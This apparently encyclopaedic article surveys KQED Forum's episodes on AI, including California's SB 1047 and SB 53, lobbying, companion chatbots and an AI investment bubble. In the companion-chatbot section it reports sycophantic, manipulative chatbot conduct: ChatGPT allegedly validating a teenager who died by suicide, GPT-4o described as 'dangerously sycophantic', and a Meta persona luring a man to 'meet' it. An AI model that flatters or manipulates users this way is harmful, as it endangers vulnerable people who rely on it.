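# KQED Forum's call-in episodes on AI labs, AI risk and California's SB 1047

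## The programme and its first AI episodes, 2023 to August 2024

Forum is the call-in programme of KQED, San Francisco's public radio station. It is more than thirty years old and airs from 9 to 11 every weekday morning. The region is also home to OpenAI, Anthropic and several other AI labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models). Since 2023, KQED has devoted a number of episodes to these companies, the dangers of their AI, and SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill, which the California legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the next month.

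Each of the two hours is a separate episode, usually on a single subject, and KQED also releases it as a podcast. On the programme's home page, *Forum with Mina Kim and Alexis Madrigal*, KQED describes the first hour as Alexis Madrigal's, for the Bay Area, and the second as Mina Kim's, for the whole of California. Madrigal's background is in magazines, chiefly *Wired* and *The Atlantic*. Kim anchored KQED's evening news and reported on health before joining Forum. The geographical split is loose. In the last week of August 2024, Madrigal's local hour carried the debate on SB 1047, a state bill, while Kim's statewide hour featured an academic from the University of Essex and a book about workers around the world. Rachael Myrow, senior editor of KQED's Silicon Valley news desk, stands in as host of either hour and has presented some of the technology episodes.

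Listeners can call a toll-free number during the broadcast, send an email, or post on Twitter, Facebook or Discord. KQED added a Bluesky account in November 2024. Listeners can also leave a voicemail before the broadcast.

For most episodes, KQED publishes a one-paragraph summary, a list of guests and the recording. Some episode pages also include a partial transcript, generated by computer and reviewed by staff, but none of the AI episodes described below has one. The questions callers asked about AI from 2023 to August 2024 are therefore available only in the recordings.

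The producers write the summaries before the broadcast. KQED posted the one for its May 2023 hour on AI regulation on the Friday afternoon before a Monday programme. The summaries are therefore a good guide to what the producers thought the subject was, but not to what the guests ended up arguing about. Some summaries put a question to the audience. The one for a June 2023 hour on sharing one's location with friends asked whether listeners loved it or whether it made them uncomfortable, and the one for a September 2024 hour on the shortage of technology jobs also included a question. None of the AI summaries from this period has a question of that sort. Listeners could still call, but the producers seem to have planned these hours around experts explaining a subject, with less weight on the audience's own experience of it.

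### Ask Forum

KQED has used AI on this archive to build an assistant called Ask Forum, which runs on the programme's Discord server and uses a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. Lowell Robinson, the station's senior producer of voice and AI, described the project in *How KQED is enriching its ‘Forum’ archive with generative AI*, an undated article in Current, a trade publication for public broadcasting.

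The assistant has two functions. It can search for episodes that match a request in ordinary words, such as "When was Rachel Maddow on?" or a request for shows about camping. If it changes the search terms to find a match, it notifies the user. It can also answer questions about what a guest said, using the interview transcript as its primary source. This second function covers only what Robinson calls "select interviews", those for which KQED has a transcript.

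Tying answers to the transcript is meant to counter a well-known weakness of language models. A model that answers from its training alone can blend text about the guest, the subject and similar interviews into a fluent account of a conversation that never took place. Robinson calls this hallucination and gives two examples: the model brings in information from elsewhere, or it mentions guests and topics that were not part of the interview. With the transcript, the model has the actual words to work from and fewer gaps to fill.

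That reasoning is sound, and Robinson plausibly concludes from it that relying on the transcript "minimizes" hallucinations. Robinson's further conclusion, that it ensures accurate responses, goes too far because a model can misread a transcript or credit the host with a guest's opinion. The transcript may also be wrong, since KQED uses automatic transcription services. Robinson gives no count of errors before or after. The method also can't help with an episode that has no transcript, so the AI episodes of 2023 would be a hard test for it.

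Ask Forum was one of several AI experiments at KQED. Staff also built a tool to suggest headlines, tried software that describes images for blind readers, and checked AI summaries for bias. A working group of editors and managers drafted rules for all these experiments. The station promised to tell its audience whenever it used AI in creating or displaying content.

### The hours of 2023

The earliest of the AI episodes, *The Fight for “Ethical AI” and the Hidden Laborers Behind Artificial Intelligence*, is undated, but its place in KQED's numbering puts it before February 2023. The guests were Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Adrienne Williams, a former Amazon delivery driver who had organised against unsafe conditions there. According to KQED, Gebru lost her job at Google for raising ethical concerns about AI, but Google said she had resigned. The two had just published an essay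 in the magazine *Noema* arguing that AI systems depend on the work of "millions of underpaid workers around the world". The producers based the episode on that essay and contrasted the repetitive, insecure work it described with the sentient machines of popular culture.

On 3 March 2023, in KQED's *How to Wrap Our Heads Around These New Shockingly Fluent Chatbots*, Madrigal discussed ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released at the end of November 2022, and an experimental chatbot that Microsoft had added to its search engine, Bing. The producers started from the idea that people find it hard to believe a program could handle language well without being intelligent, because they have never met anything else that could. They asked what people should make of software that writes sentences in any style on any topic.

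The three guests were Ted Chiang, Simon Willison and Claire Leibowicz. Chiang, a science fiction writer, had just published "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", an essay in *The New Yorker* that likens the chatbot to a degraded copy of its source. Willison is an independent software developer. Leibowicz worked on AI and media integrity at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings technology companies and civil-society groups together. Willison (2023) mentioned the appearance that day in a blog post of the same title, but recorded only that the three had talked about ChatGPT and the new generation of AI tools. It is a pity that so little of the conversation is in writing, because Chiang and Willison came from different fields and it was an open question that month whether fluent language is evidence of understanding.

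On Monday 8 May 2023 Myrow guest-hosted an hour at 9 a.m. on how governments should regulate AI. KQED said in its summary that software could already copy voices, make stylised portraits and produce thousands of fake online reviews, and that experts feared harassment, identity fraud and misinformation would grow far worse once anyone could use it. The producers wanted to know which rules would help and which "might cause more harm than good", and what consumers could do to protect themselves in the meantime. All of these worries were about people using AI to harm others, not about a model that nobody can control.

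The three guests were Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford; Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago; and Rumman Chowdhury, who builds and advises on what the industry calls responsible AI. Only Chowdhury's words from these early episodes have reached print, in *Artificial Intelligence is Booming, How Should it Be Regulated?* (2023), a notice from Harvard's internet research centre, the Berkman Klein Center, where Chowdhury held a fellowship. Chowdhury pointed out that machine learning systems, including those used in medical diagnosis and COVID vaccine distribution, had "already been a part of our lives for many many years".

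The producers had framed regulation as a response to an explosion of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and sound. If Chowdhury is right, a law written for chatbots and voice cloning would leave out the software that helps decide who gets a diagnosis or a vaccine, where a mistake can do more harm than a fake review. One could reply that medical and consumer law already covers older systems, at least in part, whereas nobody had written rules for the new ones. The written record does not show which view King and Zhao favoured. The episode's audio file is time-stamped 8:38 a.m., some twenty minutes before the hour began, so Myrow may well have recorded the conversation in advance, and it is not certain that the public could take part.

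Two public warnings about much larger dangers appeared that spring. In March more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter urging AI labs to pause training for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. On 30 May a second group published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people signed it, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field.

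No known Forum episode covers either document. Myrow was again guest host that week, this time at 10 a.m., and on the morning of the extinction statement the subject was a book about caring less about one's job. Child labour laws followed on Wednesday and the history of ice on Thursday. These bookings are weak evidence of how Forum treated the statement, because early-morning news rarely displaces a booked author and Madrigal's hour may have had other subjects. Forum also airs two hours a day, or about five hundred episodes a year, so a relevant episode could easily have been missed.

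AI came up on Friday, 2 June, in an hour about how musicians make a living, the same week that the heads of the leading AI labs signed a warning about extinction. KQED's summary said that musicians outside a streaming platform's top tier earn less than half a cent per play on average. Fraudulent streams and copycat tracks already cut into that money, and the producers were concerned that generative AI would make both easier. The guests were the rapper LaRussell, whose company promotes Bay Area artists; Zack Nestel-Patt, a bassist and union organiser; Marc Hogan of the music magazine *Pitchfork*; and Nastia Voynovskaya of KQED's arts desk.

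OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. KQED covered this local story on its news site. *How OpenAI's Origins Explain the Sam Altman Drama* ends with the question of whether OpenAI's hybrid structure, a commercial company controlled by a non-profit board, created too much friction to last. No Forum episode on the dismissal has been found, nor has any on AI from the first half of 2024.

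### James Muldoon and the data workers

On 27 August 2024, in Kim's 10 a.m. slot, Forum returned to the subject of the Gebru and Williams hour. The sole guest was James Muldoon, an associate professor at Essex and research associate at the Oxford Internet Institute, who wrote *Feeding the Machine* with Mark Graham and Callum Cant. KQED's summary of the episode, *‘Feeding the Machine’ Spotlights the Human Laborers Behind AI*, opens with the claim that technology companies like to present their products as self-sufficient systems that learn from large collections of data, when in fact the products depend on workers around the world who do repetitive tasks for long hours and low pay.

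This workforce exists because a program learns to recognise things from many examples that people have labelled with the right answer. A worker called a data annotator looks at a street photograph, draws a box around an object and types "traffic light", then repeats this for thousands more photographs. During training, the program predicts each label and adjusts itself whenever its prediction differs from the worker's. The Oxford Internet Institute says in its account of the book that without annotators to teach software the difference between a traffic light and a street sign, self-driving cars would not be on the road. Content moderators do a related job for social networks, looking through posts for violent and explicit material so that other people do not have to see it. Chatbots need human trainers as well.

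KQED included machine learning engineers in the same list of undervalued workers. This is odd for a Bay Area broadcast, since engineers at the local AI labs are among the region's best-paid employees. The argument is much stronger for annotators and moderators, who have little bargaining power and whose work customers rarely see.

This account describes a present economic harm, the pay and conditions of AI workers, so it does not depend on forecasts of what future models might do. Kim's producers wanted to discuss how to protect the rights of low-wage AI workers, which is a matter for employment law, unions and technology companies' contracts with their suppliers. Testing models for dangerous abilities, a remedy aimed at catastrophic risk, would not raise anyone's wages. A person can accept all of Muldoon's facts and also fear catastrophe, so the two positions compete mainly for attention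 and legislators' time. The day after Kim's episode, California's lawmakers passed SB 1047, which did not address annotators' pay, and on 29 August Madrigal devoted the 9 a.m. hour to the bill.

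## SB 1047 on the air, August 2024, and the veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to require companies that train the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. The bill had changed a good deal by the time Forum discussed it in August. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists ten amended versions, the last two from 19 and 22 August.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models." Until 2027, a model would count as covered only if training it used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. From 2027, a state agency would set the number of operations, while the dollar figure would rise only with inflation.

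A hypothetical example shows why the bill's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million both matter. Suppose a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. A model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 139 million chip-hours and cost $278 million, so the bill would cover it. A model that needs 8 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 56 million chip-hours and cost $111 million, but the bill would not cover it because it uses too few operations. If the rent fell below about $1.44 an hour, a developer could use more than 10²⁶ operations for less than $100 million, and the bill would not cover that model either.

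Companies often fine-tune another developer's model, meaning they train it further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would become the developer of a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, have a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

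Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, even internally, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not go ahead. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model, to the attorney general.

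SB 1047 defined critical harm to include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a published textbook.

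Under the bill, developers could not stop employees, contractors or unpaid safety advisers from taking safety concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. These rules were broader than the rest of the bill. An employee of a covered developer could report any model that seemed to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even one below the bill's thresholds, and even if the company had broken no law.

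The August amendments cut back enforcement. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, would have created a state office called the Frontier Model Division. In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, published on 21 August, Myrow reported that the amendments had removed the division. Wiener told Myrow that the changes were largely meant to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom at a time of large budget deficits. The amended bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with the power to approve or block the state's regulations.

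KQED also reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. This overstates the change. The final text allows penalties for violations that cause death, injury or property damage, and for a violation that "constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety". It also allows court orders without requiring that any harm has occurred. In a statement quoted by The Voice of San Francisco, Wiener's office similarly described the power as covering negligence that "poses an imminent threat to public safety". Penalties could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or about $28 million and $83 million for the larger model in the example.

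### The morning of 29 August

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on the afternoon of Wednesday 28 August, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). KQED's news article *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* gives 41 to 16 in the text and 41 to 9 under the photograph. Both may be early counts, since 41 votes is a bare majority of the 80-seat Assembly.

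Forum's producers had prepared for the result. KQED posted the episode page at 3:46 p.m., within minutes of the vote, and had uploaded its picture two hours earlier. The episode's title, *California Legislature Passes Controversial AI Bill*, was slightly premature, because the Senate still had to approve the Assembly's version. The Senate was not due to convene until 10 a.m. on Thursday, just as Madrigal's hour ended (California State Senate, 2024). Senators then passed the bill by 30 votes to 9, according to an encyclopaedia article under its official name, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

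Madrigal's three guests were all reporters: Myrow, Cecilia Kang of *The New York Times* and Shirin Ghaffary of Bloomberg. The panel included neither Wiener nor anyone who had campaigned against the bill. Reporters were a reasonable choice for the morning after a vote, because they can explain a complicated law quickly and have no side to defend, but listeners could not put their objections to Wiener, who wrote the bill. As with the earlier AI episodes, KQED published no transcript.

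The producers' summary lists misinformation, cyberattacks and new biological weapons as dangers the bill "aims to curb". The bill's definition of critical harm includes cyberattacks and biological weapons but not misinformation. A false story could count only under the catch-all clause, if it did damage comparable to a mass-casualty attack. The mistake may have come from the bill's official digest, which opens with a paragraph on deepfakes describing a law California already had.

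The error matters because misinformation was one of the main worries in Forum's May 2023 hour on regulation, so a regular listener could easily have concluded that the legislature had now dealt with it. The producers also wrote that the bill would "allow a kill switch" for models that go awry. The bill would have required developers to have one, which they could already do without permission.

The other Forum hour that day was an interview with former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi about her memoir. KQED's *Nancy Pelosi Explains 'The Art of Power'* (2024) is nearly 56 minutes long. KQED doesn't list a broadcast time on the episode page, but Madrigal hosted the 9 a.m. hour, so the Pelosi interview almost certainly aired at 10.

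Pelosi had attacked SB 1047 in an open letter about two weeks earlier and used nearly the same words on the air. KQED quoted her as saying that California had the knowledge, the entrepreneurs and the responsibility to do the right thing, and should not pass a bill that was "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed". She did not mention any particular provision in the quoted remarks.

Wiener was likely to run for Pelosi's San Francisco seat when she retired, possibly against her daughter Christine, and Politico had suggested that this was why Pelosi opposed the bill. She replied that the matter "has nothing to do with elections". Her denial proves little, but objections from people without a relative in the race support it. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two other members of Congress from the region, also opposed the bill, and San Francisco's mayor London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener, wanted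 more consultation before any legislation.

Forum therefore hosted one prominent campaigner against SB 1047 that day, in an hour about a book, and no campaigner for the bill.

### The arguments for and against

KQED's two news articles cover the dispute more fully. The best-known critic in them is Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive who runs an AI investment fund. Ng's main concern was open models, which anyone may download and modify. He and other critics expected the threat of a lawsuit from the attorney general to stop large companies from sharing their models with smaller companies. Ng told KQED that the bill would "make AI less safe" because researchers would have fewer advanced models to examine for faults.

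Supporters pointed out that the bill affected only companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model. That threshold addresses startups' fears about paperwork, but not Ng's concern that startups suffer when a much larger company decides not to share its models.

The bill's text answers part of the objection. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so developers would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers. The duties before release were harder to meet. A developer had to consider what other people might do to the model, including removing its safeguards, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. Because a company cannot recall an open model or cut off a user who misuses it, an open model would have been more likely to fail this test than a closed one with the same abilities.

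How much this counts against the bill depends on what the models can do. Developers could still release models that give no real help with weapons or large cyberattacks, though with extra work and some legal risk. The bill was meant to keep models that do give such help from the public.

The bill's wording left some doubt about how far a developer's responsibility went. Read literally, one clause made a developer responsible for another company's fine-tuned copy of its model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and most modifications cost far less. Yet the bill also required developers to plan for modifications in general, so the clause may have been a mistake.

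More broadly, Ng objected that SB 1047 regulated a technology instead of its harmful applications. "I don't think this bill will make AI safer," Ng told KQED, because it dealt with hypothetical risks rather than those of actual products. Ng also asked whether Silicon Valley wanted its startups to spend their money on lawyers, auditors and consultants instead of writing code. The bill's thresholds are a good answer to that point, because few startups could train a model on that scale.

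Nathan Calvin replied to the charge that the risks were hypothetical. Calvin worked for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors. Calvin said people could support SB 1047 without believing that an AI would wake up and kill everyone. They only had to think that AI might help hackers or foreign states bring down critical infrastructure, or help someone design a biological weapon.

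If Calvin was right about those dangers, a law against harmful applications would do little about them. Such attacks are already crimes, and California can't prosecute a foreign intelligence service. It can regulate a developer in San Francisco, and the developer can test the model before anyone misuses it. Ng's argument works better for everyday products such as hiring software, where the harm comes from how an employer uses the program and the cost of training is a poor guide to the danger. Neither Ng nor Calvin gave KQED any evidence on how likely a catastrophe was, and much of the disagreement depends on that likelihood.

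Leading AI companies had told governments that they would test their models for safety, and Wiener said the bill only required the testing "they have repeatedly and publicly committed to perform". This argument is strong against companies that say testing is impractical, but weaker against those that are willing to test but do not want a court to decide afterwards whether they tested well enough. Supporters also argued that Silicon Valley had a poor record of regulating itself on data privacy and hate speech. Four technology policy experts called the bill "remarkably light-touch" for the size of the risks.

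In July, Anthropic told Wiener in an open letter that it could not support the bill without changes. It wanted a law that allowed for improvements in safety practice while "minimizing rigid, ambiguous, or burdensome rules". KQED described Anthropic as the first major generative AI developer to show publicly that it would work with Wiener on the bill. Wiener said the August amendments reflected advice from Anthropic and others.

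The final text partly met Anthropic's requests. Developers would write their own safety plans and take "reasonable care", and a court could compare a company's plan with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Such a standard can change as practice improves, but it is ambiguous because a company cannot know in advance what a court will consider reasonable. Calvin was therefore too generous in calling the bill's standards "clear, predictable", at least until courts had decided a few cases.

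Elon Musk supported the bill in a post on X on the Monday before the vote. He called it "a tough call" but thought California should probably pass it, arguing that governments regulate any product that may endanger the public. Wiener told KQED that he and Musk were not fans of each other but had common ground on AI safety. Microsoft took no position and said it would prefer a federal law.

While the bill was still before the legislature, Calvin also discussed the usual objections to it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit. The interview covered startups, competition, open models and national security. Forum does not appear to have given either side a similar hour.

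### The veto and SB 53

The legislature sent the bill to Newsom on 9 September. Wiener had told KQED that Newsom "gives bills a fair shake" and listens to supporters and opponents. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, the day before the deadline.

No known Forum episode covers the veto. A KQED list of technology episodes from August 2024 to February 2025 includes none between 13 September and 28 October, and none with Wiener as a guest. The list is short and probably incomplete, so Forum may have covered the veto in an episode that isn't listed.

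The episode of 13 September was about AI in video games. Voice actors and motion-capture performers had been on strike since July over "digital replicas", AI copies of a performer's voice or movements. Their union wanted companies to ask for consent, pay fairly and be open about their use of AI. The guest list was quite different from that of the SB 1047 hour and included people directly involved in the dispute. Myrow hosted an NPR correspondent, a co-founder of a motion-capture company and two members of the union's negotiating committee, Sarah Elmaleh and Andi Norris.

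Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill on transparency, and Newsom signed it after lawmakers had narrowed it further. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they replaced the safety and security protocols with "frontier AI frameworks", which only large developers must have. Companies with revenue below $500 million need only produce a simpler transparency report. Lawmakers also limited the definition of some kinds of safety incident to events that actually cause harm, and exempted risks from information that is already public, much as SB 1047 had.

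SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main requirements are published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports within 15 days. SB 1047 had counterparts to all three, but would have given developers only 72 hours to report an incident. SB 53's main requirements leave out the parts of SB 1047 that could have changed what a company built or released, and not only what it had to disclose: a shutdown capability, a yearly outside audit and a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. No Forum episode on SB 53 has been found either.

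## Lobbying, Washington and the AI business, October 2024 to 2025

On 29 October 2024, a month after Newsom's veto and a week before the presidential election, Forum discussed the technology industry's influence on lawmakers. Mina Kim's only guest at 10 a.m. was Charles Duhigg, whose article "Silicon Valley, the New Lobbying Monster" had appeared in *The New Yorker* that month. According to KQED, super PACs with money from large technology companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to protect the companies' interests in cryptocurrency and AI. Duhigg argued that the industry had quietly become one of the most powerful lobbies in American politics and was using that power, as other industries had, "to bully, cajole, and remake the nation as it sees fit".

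As before, the callers' questions from this episode and the later ones described here are available only in the recordings.

A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited amounts on an election, provided it does not give the money to a candidate or plan the spending with one. Most of the money goes on advertising. Duhigg's "cajole" and "bully" can be read as two ways of using a super PAC. To cajole, a group pays for advertisements supporting candidates who favour light regulation, and the winners know it helped them. Bullying can be cheaper. A group spends heavily against one candidate who wants strict rules, and other politicians, worried about their own elections, stop talking about the subject without the group having to spend against them. The attack advertisements need not mention crypto or AI, because their purpose is to defeat the candidate.

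This kind of influence is hard to measure because a politician who keeps quiet out of fear looks the same as one who never wanted the rules. KQED's total also combines crypto and AI, so it doesn't show how much the AI companies spent. SB 1047 had divided the industry, so Duhigg's description of the industry as united fits that fight poorly. The money also does not always work. Transformer (November 2026), in "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy", judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the 2026 midterm elections and that groups in favour of AI safety did well.

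### The hands-off forecast

Rachael Myrow guest-hosted Forum at 10 a.m. on Monday 11 November 2024, six days after Donald Trump won the presidency. The guests were Elizabeth Dwoskin of *The Washington Post*, Kelsey Piper of Vox's newsletter Future Perfect and Jeremy Owens of the financial news site MarketWatch. Trump had clashed with the technology companies in his first term, but some of their best-known leaders supported him in the 2024 campaign. The producers wrote that Trump "is expected to take a hands-off approach to regulation" of AI, despite growing concern about its effects on society, and might also enforce competition law less strictly than President Biden.

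For more than a year, the forecast about AI looked right, or even too cautious. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order to curb states' ability to regulate AI, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 still took effect the next month.

In June 2026 the federal government changed course. Another executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which officials would see the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's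 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) concluded that this amounts to licensing in practice.

The forecast was wrong about how far the government would intervene but closer to right about written rules. Washington used powers it already had and did not set up a licensing scheme by law. This may be worse for an AI lab. SB 1047's standard of "reasonable care" was vague, but a developer could at least read it and argue about it in court. In early November 2026, The Information reported in "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" that the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework. In 2024 people usually asked whether there would be more or less regulation, which left out the possibility that the government would intervene forcefully without publishing its criteria.

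### Companion chatbots and artificial general intelligence

Forum's AI episodes of 2025 were mostly about products and the companies that sell them. The first, in January, was *AI Companions Are Always There For You, But At What Cost?*, with Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* and Nitasha Tiku of *The Washington Post*. An AI companion is a chatbot that plays a friend, partner or counsellor. The producers wrote that millions of people used companion apps for more than an hour a day and that most reported good experiences. They added that the apps might be addictive, encourage harmful behaviour and leave people more isolated.

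The producers also promised to "hear about your experiences with them". None of the AI summaries from 2023 to August 2024 had invited listeners in this way. The subject made the invitation useful because anyone who talks to a chatbot every night can describe the experience, while few people can tell a radio host anything useful about the risk of an AI-designed weapon. But a person who has become dependent on a companion may well enjoy it, so the good experiences that most users report do not rule out the harm the producers had in mind.

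Tiku returned in May for KQED's *What's Next in Artificial Intelligence?*, a news round-up with Jeff Horwitz of *The Wall Street Journal* and Kylie Robison of *Wired*. They discussed subjects ranging from chatbots presented as the user's friend to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which KQED described as going beyond individual tasks and processing information "in a close-to human form".

That definition is a little misleading. AI labs generally define AGI by its abilities, roughly as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and not by how closely it resembles a human mind. A program could replace an accountant or help someone attack a power grid without thinking like a person, so a listener who waits for humanlike thought before worrying may wait too long. The same confusion makes companion chatbots persuasive, because they sound human regardless of how they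 work internally.

On Tuesday 9 September, at 10 a.m., Horwitz, now with Reuters, returned for the episode *Your AI Chatbot Is Designed to Keep You Talking*, alongside Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times*. Both had investigated cases in which conversations with a chatbot ended badly. In one, a Meta chatbot with a female persona convinced a vulnerable man to "meet" it in person. In the other, a California teenager had talked to ChatGPT for months. This was almost certainly Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 and whose parents had sued OpenAI in San Francisco two weeks earlier. According to KQED's *Child Safety Groups Demand Mental Health Guardrails*, they allege that ChatGPT made their son psychologically dependent by continually encouraging and validating whatever he expressed.

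Training could plausibly explain this. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Training then strengthens whatever earned the high ratings, including flattery, and researchers call the result sycophancy. It is merely annoying in a conversation about a recipe, but it can lead a chatbot to agree with a person's despair. A company could produce such a chatbot without intending to keep anyone talking, so the behaviour alone doesn't prove that it was "designed", as KQED put it. Proving that would require evidence of what the company aimed for or knew.

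KQED reported that seven more lawsuits, filed in November, accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, too early and despite warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". The plaintiffs allege that the model brought on delusions and, in four cases, drove people to suicide. Even if these allegations are true, a handful of cases among hundreds of millions of users cannot establish how common the harm is.

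If the families are right, the cases support Andrew Ng's view that SB 1047 had the wrong focus, since none of these deaths would have counted as a critical harm under the bill. But the complaint that a company ignored warnings before release is about safety testing, which the bill's supporters wanted the law to require.

No 2025 Forum episode has been found with an author who argues for or against the risk of human extinction, or about the leadership of OpenAI, though there may have been some. Another KQED programme, *Close All Tabs*, had two critics of the whole debate as guests, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute. Their book *The AI Con* rejects both the "boosters", who promise wonders from AI, and the "doomers", who expect catastrophe. In KQED's summary, they see the two as "really flip sides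 of the same coin", since both assume that AI will be immensely powerful, and they think the excitement hides harm that is already happening. This reasonably explains why a company might tolerate frightening predictions about its own product, but it has no bearing on whether the predictions are true, which depends on what the models can do.

### The race and the bubble

On 17 April 2025 Forum's guest was Gary Rivlin, a journalist who had spent more than a year in the Bay Area following AI founders and the venture capitalists who fund them. KQED's *Artificial Intelligence’s Promises and Perils with Gary Rivlin* describes the resulting book, *AI Valley*, as a look inside both the start-ups and the giants "trying to keep up" (Microsoft, Meta and Google), but the book's subtitle puts Microsoft and Google at the front of a "Trillion-Dollar Race".

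Both descriptions fit, at different stages. A start-up can be first with a product, as OpenAI was with ChatGPT. Staying in front is harder, because each new model costs more to train than the last. A company like Google can pay for the training out of existing profits, run the models in its own data centres and add them to products people already use. A start-up has to raise the money first and rent the computers, often from a giant it competes with.

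Even so, Google's size has not put it ahead. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model third, behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's, in "Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon". The barrier to competing seems to have been money more than age, and Anthropic and OpenAI, both younger than Google, found investors to provide it.

KQED's *If We Are in an AI Bubble, What Happens if it Pops?*, a 9 a.m. episode from November 2025, discussed whether those investors were being sensible. The guests were Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic*, co-author of an article on how an AI crash would happen, and Brian Merchant, who had written in *Wired* that AI may be "the ultimate bubble". KQED does not name the host, who was presumably Madrigal, and gives the date as "Wednesday, November 4", but 4 November 2025 was a Tuesday. Tuesday is the more likely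 day, because California held a special election then and the results would have been the natural subject for Wednesday morning.

A bubble forms when buyers who expect to resell for more push a price above anything that future earnings could justify. AI labs and large technology companies order data centres full of chips, mainly from Nvidia. The orders raise Nvidia's profits and share price. Rising shares attract more investment in AI, much of which buys more chips. Customers must pay enough for AI to cover the cost of the chips before the chips become obsolete. If they don't, the orders stop, Nvidia's profits and share price fall, and investment in AI falls too.

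The damage from a crash would depend largely on debt. On a podcast that month, Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?*, Merchant and two other guests discussed a possible crash in light of the dot-com bust of 2001 and the housing crisis of 2008. The losses in 2001 fell mostly on shareholders, while those in 2008 fell on banks that had lent against houses, and the whole economy suffered. An AI boom paid for out of Google's profits would end more like 2001, but one that ran on borrowed money could end more like 2008.

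Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that from the company's vantage point "we see something very different" from a bubble. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's adviser on AI, called the boom an "investment super-cycle". OPB's *Here’s why concerns about an AI bubble are bigger than ever* (2025) points out that the people who dismissed the worry were those with the most to gain from continued spending. That doesn't prove them wrong, but Huang's evidence is weak because Nvidia sees orders for chips, which would be excellent in a bubble until it burst.

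To show how much of the economy was at stake, the producers wrote that AI "contributed to 1.1% of GDP growth" in the first half of 2025. They almost certainly meant 1.1 percentage points. By the government's estimates that autumn, the American economy had grown at an annual rate of about 1.6 per cent in those six months, so 1.1 points would be about two-thirds of all growth. Taken literally, the producers' figure would be less than 0.02 percentage points, too little to make a crash a concern. Even 1.1 points overstates AI's net effect, because statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP and many of the chips come from abroad.

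In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion, twelve times that of a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune ("Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter", November 2026). The Next Web put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, more than its revenue ("OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen", November 2026). Investors still valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, according to the Associated Press ("Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever", November 2026).

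## AI agents and Anthropic's Mythos, 2026

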